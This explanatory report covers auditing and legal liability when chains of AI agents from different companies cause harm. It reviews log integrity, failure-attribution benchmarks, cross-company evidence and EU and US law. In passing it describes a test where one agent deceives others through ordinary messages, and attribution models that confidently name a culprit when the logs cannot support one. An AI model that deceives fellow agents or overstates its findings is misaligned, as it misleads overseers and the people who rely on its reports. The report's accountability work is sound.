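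They grade the protection of evidence on four levels. At the first and lowest, a company can change its log without anyone noticing. At the second, it can't delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the fourth, digital signatures let outsiders check the log without trusting the company that kept it. A company can't add this protection retroactively. If C signs its log the day after P complains, the signature proves only that nobody has changed the log since C signed it.

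### How one missing field blocks a verdict

An audit can find that the system complied with a rule, that it broke the rule, or that the rule is undecidable from the log. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that is missing from every log entry that could help decide it. This follows in one step, because deciding the rule requires those entries to contain, between them, every field it depends on.

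Suppose P's contract with A forbids any payment above 10,000 euros that relies on a company record more than 30 days old. To check whether a payment broke this rule, an auditor needs its amount, its date and the date of the record. A's log has the first two. D's reply to C included the record's date, but C left it out of its answer to B. The auditor can still get the date if C or D stored the reply and gives access to its log. But if C stored only the word "match" and D noted only that it had answered a query, the auditor can't settle the question, whatever else the four companies logged. D could look up the record today, but it may have updated its database since.

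The paper also measures the share of rules that can be decided from a log. If P has five rules and two of them depend on the record's date, losing the date field cuts the share from 100% to 60%.

The proposition is slightly too strict, because a payment of 500 euros would satisfy P's rule whatever the record's date. For 40,000 euros, though, the date is essential. Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, but it means P has to get the field into the log format before the task starts. The result also covers only rules that a program can check. No log field could show whether C "used a reliable source" unless someone first defined "reliable".

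### How ready current software is

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools. The first scans the code of agent systems for security flaws. In six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

These findings measure security and only indirectly auditability. An attacker who can make a tool run any command can plausibly also corrupt its records, but we can't reliably infer from a project's security how much it logs. The raw count may also overstate the number of real flaws. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, with a later version of the scanner, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms.

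Another tool, Aegis, shows that good records needn't slow agents down much. It checks each tool call before it runs and adds a signed entry to a log. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. But Aegis was better at identifying the agent that made a call than at recording the chain of delegation behind it. In the payment example, it would record that C queried D, but it might not record that C was working for B, B for A, and A for P.

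The third tool is for cases where the logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a way to make the text itself traceable. Each agent's choice of words follows a slight statistical pattern linked to a secret key, and an auditor who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its accuracy was only 21% to 24%, though the methods it was compared with reached no more than about 4%. All the agents must have used the method from the start, and detecting the pattern takes a reasonable amount of text, so C's answer, "match", would be too short.

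The same research group developed all three tools, and it has not yet carried out a complete audit of a single working system.

### Finding the step at fault

Even with a complete log, someone has to find the mistake in it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). Three experts marked the agent and the step at fault in each run. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best accuracy language models achieved on the same task was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

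In the benchmark, a mistake is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest determines who is responsible. In the payment example, all four companies made a decisive mistake, so D would be responsible under this rule because it acted first.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which moves the blame to a later agent if that agent had the explicit job of catching such mistakes and missed one. If B had agreed to check C's evidence, B would be at fault instead of D. The two benchmarks would therefore mark different answers as correct for the same events, and choosing between them requires deciding how much checking B was obliged to do. According to *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026),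 some recent work accepts several defensible answers for one failure, which would suit P's case better.

Researchers have tried several designs since 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) give newer models the transcript and ask them to identify the fault. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) work backwards from the final result. Their program finds the steps that fed into it by following handovers, and distinctive numbers and names that recur in different steps. It then shows a language model those steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) record a language model's internal activations at each step of the transcript, rather than asking it for an answer, and train a small second model to pick out the faulty step from them.

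| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, hand-built system | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
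| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, with 156 steps per run on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | – | 33.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro | – | 91.4% |

Progress has been fast, but the last row is misleading. Researchers planted the errors in Who&When Pro, and ReCast was trained on other runs from the same benchmark. Choosing a step at random succeeds 26% of the time on Who&When Pro, compared with 6% on the hand-built system's runs in Who&When. The 82.1% may also be imprecise, because the percentages in that test are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs, where one run changes the score by 3.6 points.

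Part of the remaining difficulty may be getting models to use the information they have. Zheng and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of runs from automatically built teams, while a simple statistical test on its internal activations identified it in 48%.

These tools are already useful to engineers, who lose only a few minutes if the first suggestion is wrong. But P might use the result to accuse a company, and a method that identifies the wrong agent in three cases out of ten is a poor basis for that.

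### What a log needs to show the cause

Success also depends on what the log contains. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with full records of what each agent received, what it produced and how the system was set up. Their method found the right step in 30% of runs when it had the full records, but in only 17% when they hid the agents' inputs and the set-up. They estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone. Restarting a run from a suspected step, to see whether a change there prevented the failure, raised the success rate with full records only to 33%.

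The tests in *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) are closer to P's problem. An agent picks a reference to the wrong record, and a later step uses it to update that record. The update succeeds, so the error goes unnoticed until a final check. When given the full log, five leading language models identified the step where the error began in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to fields that fit two common monitoring standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. The models could still detect failed runs almost perfectly, but they found the step where the error began at most 0.5% of the time. Deleting only the record of which reference the agent had chosen reduced every model's score to zero. A company could therefore follow one of these standards, keep millions of log entries, and still be unable to tell P anything except that something had gone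 wrong, which P would already know.

They also built pairs of runs whose logs looked identical but whose errors began in different places, so the only justified answer was that the origin of the error could not be determined from the logs. Two of the five models named a culprit every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. For a company that might face the accusation, such a tool is worse than one that finds nothing.

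### When four companies each hold part of the log

In all of these tests, one research team had the complete log. None of them spans several companies with separate records and conflicting interests.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this kind of reconstruction. The researchers ran agents over three communication protocols, including Agent2Agent (A2A), and had one participant mislead the others through ordinary messages. A language model then had to name the culprit. Its score, which counts both missed culprits and false accusations, was 20% with A2A's own logs and 100% when the researchers added records linking which agent was chosen, what reached it, which agent first relied on the message and what followed. Under BCS, a protocol with a central coordinator, the model scored 69% with the ordinary logs alone. But the researchers could link the records because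 they controlled every agent, and they had planted the culprit themselves.

For P's payment, the evidence might be spread out like this:

| Company | What its log probably contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | P's order, B's "pass", the payment | C, D and the record |
| B | A's request, C's "match" | The record's date, perhaps the amount |
| C | B's request, D's record, its own answer | P and the payment |
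| D | C's query, the record it returned | The purpose of the query |

No single company could determine whether the payment broke P's 30-day rule, even if all four kept excellent logs. Reid and colleagues call this a "broken attribution chain". Combining the four companies' logs is harder than placing them side by side.

Mismatched clocks are one obstacle. If C's clock is two seconds ahead of B's, the combined log can show B receiving C's answer two seconds before C sends it. The companies can give every message a reference number that the reply has to repeat, so that an auditor can work out the order of events without relying on clocks.

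The companies may also use the same word for different things. A field called "date" could contain the date of the record in D's log and the date of the query in C's. An auditor who mistook the query date for the record date would conclude that C had used a fresh record.

Companies also have reasons not to share the logs at all. An identity check can contain home addresses and copies of passports, and European data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, for only as long as they need it. An auditor would prefer them to keep everything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. C's log would also expose its choice of data provider and perhaps the instructions it gives its specialist. If the log records that C ignored a three-year-old date, C has a further reason to keep it private.

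### Sharing evidence without sharing everything

Reid and colleagues recommend that each company keep and sign a log of its own agents' actions. A shared identity system would let an auditor connect these logs, and a shared log would show whether anyone had changed them. Signing commits a company to its version of events, whether or not that version is true. The companies also have to agree on these arrangements in advance, including what their terms mean. Such agreement is realistic for members of one marketplace but much less so for agents that meet on the open web. Even among willing companies, no institution is clearly in charge of connecting different software vendors' identity systems.

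*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a way to reveal less. The company that receives a request logs who made it, when, and which tool and model were involved, but stores only a fingerprint of the details. If D later produces the record it says the query was about, anyone can calculate that query's fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. Until D cooperates, the fingerprint can't replace the missing field. The details may also be easy to guess. If the detail is a date in the past ten years, there are only about 3,650 possibilities, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Adding a secret random number before calculating the fingerprint prevents this, but somebody then has to keep the number safe.

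A neutral log keeper could store these fingerprints for everyone. A common method produces fingerprints of 32 bytes each, so a million handovers a day would need only 32 megabytes. The keeper would see how busy each company was but not what it did, and C could no longer rewrite an entry unnoticed after the fraud. C could still delete its log, though, or have entered something false in the first place. A keeper that held the full logs would still have the records if C deleted its own, but it would cost more, attract hackers, and need all four companies to trust it with their secrets.

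A cryptographic proof could show that C followed a rule and reveal nothing else. If D signed the date of its record, C could prove that the date was within the past 30 days without showing the record or naming D. This takes extra computing, and somebody has to write the rule before the task begins. A proof about dates would not help if the fraud involved something nobody had thought of, such as a changed bank account. Nian and colleagues consider privacy-preserving methods plausible but do not establish which would keep enough detail for an audit.

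*AUDITA* (2026) describes a stricter system, which rejects any command that doesn't cite the messages it is based on and requires a receipt for every delivery. To test a suspected cause, the system runs the events again with that step changed. The paper reports that the main burden is computing power. If the agents belonged to separate companies, B, C and D would also each have to preserve the exact version of their model and let an outsider restart their agent. If the model runs on another provider's servers, the test gives a probability instead of an exact answer.

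### Who can demand the logs

P's contract with A can include a right to inspect A's logs, but it gives P no right to inspect C's. P could require A to obtain the same right from B, and B from C, and so on, but if one contract omitted the clause, P would have no contractual route to the logs beyond that point.

Some European laws require such clauses. If A handles personal data on P's behalf, the GDPR requires A to let P audit how it does so, and passes this duty down the chain. If P is a bank and A supports a critical function, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the contract to give P access and audit rights, and the rules on subcontracting extend these rights further down the chain. People whose data C processed can ask for a copy of that data but aren't entitled to the whole log.

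The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record which database the system checked a person against, which is close to the information P is missing.

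The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, like recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products like medical devices. Even then, the authorities will have the right to demand logs from a provider, but P will not, even if the vetting counts as high-risk. The duties also cover only logs under a company's control, so A would not have to obtain C's.

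If P sues, a court may order a company to hand over evidence. American courts can order this quite broadly, but many European courts expect a claimant to identify the documents it wants, which is difficult if P has never heard of D. The EU's Product Liability Directive makes it easier to get evidence about defective products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only individuals who suffer certain kinds of harm, so it would not help a company that lost money.

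All of these rights depend on the log still existing. P may not discover the fraud until its accountants review the year's payments. If no law or contract requires D to keep its replies, D may have deleted them within a week.

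## Who pays when a distant agent causes harm

Even if all the logs survive and P can show exactly where the record's date disappeared and who made which mistake, it still has to find a company that owes it 40,000 euros and can pay. This is a question of liability, a legal obligation to pay for or repair a harm. P could try to recover the money from the fraudster, but fraudsters are hard to find and tend to spend what they take. That leaves A, the only company P has a contract with.

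### Claims that pass from contract to contract

Tomašev and colleagues want liability in a chain of agents to follow the contracts, so that nobody can escape by blaming a subcontractor. If every claim succeeded in full, from P's against A to C's against D, the 40,000 euros would come from D. With some invented but fairly ordinary contract terms, the result is very different:

| Claim | Amount claimed | What limits it | Amount paid |
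|---|---|---|---|
| P against A | €40,000 | A's terms cap its liability at a year's fees | €6,000 |
| A against B | €6,000 | B's terms set a lower cap | €2,000 |
| B against C | €2,000 | C is insolvent and pays its creditors 10% | €200 |
| C against D | €200 | D's terms promise nothing about the age of its records | €0 |

P ends up 34,000 euros short. A loses 4,000, B 1,800 and C 200, while D loses nothing.

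Courts generally enforce such caps between businesses, although many won't apply them to a company that caused the loss deliberately or through gross negligence. A cap tied to fees suits P badly because the fee depends on the cost of running a check, while the loss depends on the size of the payment.

The claims could also stop sooner. B has to show that C broke a promise, but C may have promised only to match the supplier to an official record, which it did. If B found C's agent on the open web, the two companies may have no contract. If C's logs are missing, B may have no proof. If B would spend 5,000 euros on lawyers to recover 2,000, it won't sue.

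To get around insolvency, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that C deposit money before it starts work. A program holds the deposit until the job is done. B can dispute the result within a fixed period by depositing a matching sum, and if software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. But to cover P's loss, C would have to deposit 40,000 euros for an identity check that it might sell for one euro. P may also discover the fraud long after the dispute period has ended, when the only penalty left for C would be damage to its reputation.

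### The rule on subagents

The law has dealt with subdelegation between people for centuries. In the law of agency, an "agent" is a person or organisation, such as a broker or a lawyer, that agrees to act on behalf of someone else (the "principal") and under their control. Section 3.15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The principal must authorise the appointment, explicitly or implicitly. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

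If A is P's agent in this sense and had authority to bring in B, A can't defend itself by saying the mistake was B's. Under the same rule, a subagent owes duties to both the principal and the agent that appointed it, so P might have a claim against B even without a contract between them.

This rule doesn't fit software exactly, because only a person or an organisation can be an agent in the legal sense, and the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as tools of whoever uses them. B's coordinator therefore can't be a subagent, but company B can. Applying the rule to the company seems workable, since a firm usually can't disown an order from its automated purchasing system by saying that no employee saw it.

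It is harder to say whether the companies further down act for P. D sells records to anyone who pays, which makes it look like an ordinary supplier. C may never have heard of P and take instructions only from B. A could also try to limit its liability by arguing that it merely found B on P's behalf. B could then count as P's own agent, and A would answer only for choosing B carelessly. When A's assistant picks B in half a second under terms that nobody read, a court could plausibly describe the appointment either way.

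### A stranger with no contract

Suppose C's specialist also accidentally posts online a copy of a passport belonging to a director of another, honest supplier. She lives in California, and a thief borrows $15,000 in her name. She has no contract with anyone in the chain, so she has to rely on tort law, which makes people pay for certain harms even without a contract.

| Route | What she has to show | Main difficulty in a chain |
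|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company owed her a duty of care, broke it and so caused her loss | Weaker against companies further from the mistake |
| Employer-type liability | Someone whom the defendant employed or controlled harmed her while doing its work | The companies are independent, and software is not an employee |
| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of harm that the law covers | It is unclear what the product is and who made it |

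P's strongest negligence claim is against C, which should have tested whether its specialist leaks documents. To win against B, P would have to show that B was careless in choosing or supervising C, and the connection to A is weaker still. Courts also often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which is a particular problem if P sues D directly. A company that supplies wrong information is usually liable only to people it knew, or should have known, would rely on it, and D did not know P existed.

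Employer-type liability (*respondeat superior*) would spare her from proving that B was careless. But it generally doesn't extend to independent contractors, and C is one. Srinivasan adds in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that it requires a principal who authorised the conduct, and that the line of authority breaks when agents on their own hand work to other companies' agents.

Product liability can apply even when the manufacturer was careful. Under the American component parts doctrine, a company that sells a sound component usually isn't liable for a defect in the finished product unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component. The doctrine assumes that somebody chose the components in advance. B's coordinator chose C while the task was running, so a court would have to decide whether B "assembled" a product from parts it never specified. Srinivasan leaves this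 open. A court might reasonably answer yes, because B decided to let its software choose, but it would also have to decide whether an identity check is a product or a service.

She could also sue several companies together. But Srinivasan argues that without a record of what each agent told the next, it would be nearly impossible to show what each one contributed, and a court would have no basis for dividing the blame.

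California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. C therefore can't say that its specialist acted on its own when it posted the passport. When several companies' systems interact, AB 316 read literally takes this defense away from all of them, since each developed or used an AI system, although Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which company loses it. The law's real gap is that each company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault, as C could say of B.

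### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from becoming diluted along a chain. At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the principal for new authority. If A's assistant had accepted liability, P would have recovered its 40,000 euros from A without needing to know about B, C or D.

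The insurance looks cheap at first. Suppose A handles 100,000 payments a year, averaging 4,000 euros, and loses one in 20,000.

yearly losses = 100,000/20,000 × 4,000 = 20,000 euros

A could cover this by charging an extra 20 cents per payment. But that covers only the average loss, and many payments could fail together. If D's database goes wrong for a day and 1,000 bad payments get through, A owes 4 million euros at once, and so might every other customer that depends on D. A large bank or cloud company could absorb that. A start-up with 50,000 euros can sign the same promise, but P would never collect more than 50,000. A firebreak is therefore worth little unless A has enough capital or buys insurance. An insurer would probably want to know which data providers A depends on. That would give A a reason to look down the chain, which it didn't have when P bore the loss.

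The second option can require more approvals than a person can review carefully. Suppose P orders 200 payments a day and each involves three handovers after A. If every handover needs approval and each approval takes half a minute, someone at P spends five hours a day approving 600 requests. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking, and suggest asking for approval only when a task is risky or uncertain. If P had to approve handovers only for payments above 10,000 euros, and these were 2% of the total, it would get a manageable 12 requests a day.

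Even then, P would see something like "B wants to use C for an identity check", and P knows nothing about C. The useful question was whether to pay 40,000 euros based on a three-year-old record. An agent can ask that only once it has the evidence, which is after the handovers.

A will also be tempted to ask for P's approval every time, because accepting liability costs A money, while asking costs almost nothing and shifts the risk to P. The clerk at P would then have approved everything. A rule could reduce this temptation by letting A rely on P's approval only if A had told P the facts that mattered. Nobody seems to have tried firebreaks yet.

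### What courts have said about buyers

Supply-chain lawsuits are the closest thing to a track record for claims against a distant buyer. The claimants have mostly lost or settled, but for various reasons, few of which concern whether a buyer should be responsible for its suppliers.

In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six people from Mali said that traffickers had taken them to Ivory Coast as children and forced them to work on cocoa farms. They sued Nestlé's American company and the food trader Cargill under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. The companies owned no farms in Ivory Coast, but they bought cocoa from farms there and supplied them with training, fertiliser, tools and cash. The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs eight to one because nearly everything they complained of had happened in Africa,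 and general business decisions at an American head office weren't enough to connect the case to the United States.

In *Doe v. Apple*, children who had worked in Congolese cobalt mines, and relatives of children who had died there, sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. An American law on human trafficking allows claims against anyone who knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that they knew or should have known used forced labour. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain is not participation in a venture, because an ordinary purchase doesn't make the buyer and seller partners in a common undertaking. On that reading, how much the companies knew mattered little.

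Twenty-four migrant workers sued Dyson in England, saying they had endured forced labour at a Malaysian factory that made parts for its appliances. Dyson denied liability. The courts considered only whether the case should be heard in England or Malaysia. The High Court chose Malaysia in 2023, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in December 2024, partly because the main Dyson companies in the case were in England and had managed their policies on suppliers' working conditions from there. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. Dyson later settled without admitting liability, so no English court decided whether Dyson owed the workers a duty of care.

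In 2019, a German court dismissed the claim against the retailer KiK over the Karachi factory fire because the survivors and relatives had sued too late under Pakistani law, so it never reached that point either.

These cases show that a harmed stranger can spend years arguing about geography, deadlines and the meaning of one phrase. Geography will also be an issue in chains of agents, since C's company, its servers and the passport's owner may be in three different countries.

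The reasoning in the Apple case applies less well here. No one could link a particular miner's cobalt to a particular phone, but a good log can link P's order to the identity check at C. B also asked C to do a specific job as part of a larger one, which seems closer to a shared venture than buying metal on a world market is. D, which sold a record to an unknown customer, is more like the cobalt sellers.

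The Dyson case suggests that supervising B closely could make A easier to sue. Dyson's efforts to manage its suppliers helped the workers bring their claim in England. A's lawyers might conclude that a company with no policy on subcontractors is harder to sue, which would discourage the oversight that due diligence laws are meant to encourage.

### The law in December 2026

Few if any disputes over chains of agents from different vendors had reached the courts by June, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Rulings on single systems suggest that courts will look for a company to hold responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was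 responsible for its own actions.

Workday sells software that screens job applicants, and a US court let discrimination claims against the company proceed on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. The early ruling didn't decide whether anyone had discriminated, but it means that a vendor in B's or C's position can face a direct claim from a stranger. In March 2026, a US federal court provisionally blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to its users' Amazon accounts. The agent had the users' permission but not Amazon's. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, P's authority would not be enough to let A's assistant into someone else's system.

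Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers and can take companies to court. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he said that agents are tools and that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone told it to do. Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson also said that when companies had described their systems as out of control, the audit trails showed the systems following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reads this as a strong hint that companies should keep detailed logs of who authorised what. But the remarks aren't a rule, and they don't settle much about who is liable in a chain of agents. If P instructs A, A instructs B, B instructs C and C queries D, liability that follows the instruction could fall on any of them, including P.

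The tool theory also works poorly for crimes. The main American hacking law covers people who intentionally break into a computer, but an agent may do so without anyone having intended it. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from the law professor Gabriel Weil that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable.

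Under Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which starts to apply on 9 December, AI providers count as manufacturers and must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they weren't at fault. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers components that a third party adds with the manufacturer's consent. B could count as having consented to C's specialist because it let its coordinator choose freely. That would partly answer Srinivasan's question about parts selected during the task, but no court has tested this reading.

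But the directive wouldn't help P or the passport's owner. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses. Its preamble also says that information is not a product, so an outdated record probably isn't a defective product. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault easier to prove. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament now want new legislation. Until it comes, each country's own rules on fault will decide most cases. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* warns that this could leave companies with high costs and many victims with little practical help.

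Members of the US Congress have several proposals, none of which is law:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developers of the most advanced models | Unintended actions by their models against third parties |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | AI developers | Harm to third parties, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking |

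*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented the SAFE AI Act in November as a set of safety duties with civil penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the draft's liability rule ambitious, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. A third proposal, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would create both criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

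The first two would skip the chain and hold whoever built the model directly responsible. That could help the passport's owner, who had no part in the task and was harmed by something C's specialist was never supposed to do. It would help P less, since P ordered the task itself and lost money over an incomplete answer, and it is a stretch to call leaving out a date an action against a third party. The company that trained C's model may also be the wrong one to hold responsible if the fault was that C never tested its specialist on old records.

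### Liability for the first tier

Lawmakers could instead make A liable to P for everything that happens further down the chain. P knows who A is and wouldn't have to prove which agent made the mistake. A chose B and can negotiate with it, refuse to use it or buy insurance. Article 28 of the GDPR already works this way for personal data, whereas a claimant under the French vigilance law has to prove that the company at the top was itself at fault.

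The objection is that A would pay for mistakes it couldn't see. As with a duty to investigate, A might respond by using only a few large suppliers, in this case ones that can afford to compensate it. D would have no new reason to update its records unless A could pass the cost down through the contracts, and those contracts contain the caps that caused the original problem. A could also be a thinly funded company that exists mainly to shield a richer parent from customers' claims, so the rule would have to require insurance or minimum capital.

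### Liability for the party best able to prevent the harm

A long-standing idea in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. In the payment example, A could have telephoned the supplier for perhaps 10 euros, B could have repeated the check for 2 euros, and C could have passed on the record's date for a tiny fraction of a cent. If C had to pay for the harm, it would presumably start including dates, making everyone safer at almost no cost. Lawfare makes the same general case for using tort law to push AI developers towards safer practices.

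But after a loss, someone has to work out which company could have prevented it most cheaply, using records that the companies may not have kept. Each company would argue that another could have done so for less. C, for example, would point out that its date would have been useless if B had dropped it. The outcome would be hard to predict, and a company that doesn't expect to pay has little reason to take more care.

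The best-placed company may also be unable to judge the risk. Suppose D charges 20 cents for a record and one query in 100,000 leads to a 40,000-euro loss. If D were liable, its expected cost would be 40 cents per query, twice its price. D doesn't know which queries relate to large payments, so it would have to charge everyone more, including customers who only want a company's postal address. A has that information and could charge extra only for large payments.

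Srinivasan mentions a compromise in which the law could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless the developer shows otherwise. B would then have a strong reason to keep evidence that could clear it. The presumption would be harder to apply where several agents coordinate, as in this case, where A's assistant also delegated work.

### Liability for everyone together

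Under joint and several liability, P could collect the whole 40,000 euros from any liable company, and the companies would then settle their shares among themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with AI risks, drafted a product liability bill for American states that would allow this along the whole chain of companies behind an advanced model. The alternative is for each company to pay only its own share.

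Suppose a court puts 10% of the fault on A, 20% on B, 40% on C and 30% on D, and C is insolvent. If each company pays only its own share, P gets 24,000 euros and bears the loss of C's 16,000. With joint liability, P gets the full 40,000 euros and the solvent companies cover C's share. Unlike in the chain of contracts, A could then claim D's share directly from D, although they have no contract.

Europe already has a version of this for personal data. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several companies were involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it and can recover the others' shares afterwards. A company is not liable if it proves it was in no way responsible. If the passport's owner lived in the EU, this would probably be her best option, because she could sue whichever company she could find.

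One objection to joint liability is that it is unfair. P might sue only A, which would pay 40,000 euros for a tenth of the fault and then have to recover the others' shares from them. A specialist that earns a few cents per task could face a claim for the whole loss, which might drive small companies out of the market or make them uninsurable. P must still show that each company it sues was liable, so joint liability helps P more when a company is insolvent than when evidence is missing.

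Critics of strict liability say that it discourages innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good answer for a company that can charge for the benefits it creates. It is weaker for D, because D's 20-cent records may be worth far more to its customers than they pay.

For P, first-tier liability backed by insurance seems the best of the three, because P could get its money back without finding C or D. The passport's owner has no first tier to claim against and may know only C, or only the website where her passport appeared, so joint liability suits her better. A law could use first-tier liability for customers and joint liability for strangers.

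Under any of these rules, companies could still try to shift the cost by contract. A provider with enough bargaining power can make its customers promise to reimburse it for any claims, so the customers end up paying for a liability the law placed on the provider. Another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would void such promises when they protect the developer of an advanced model. P would need similar protection against A, whose standard terms could otherwise cap the new liability at a year's fees.
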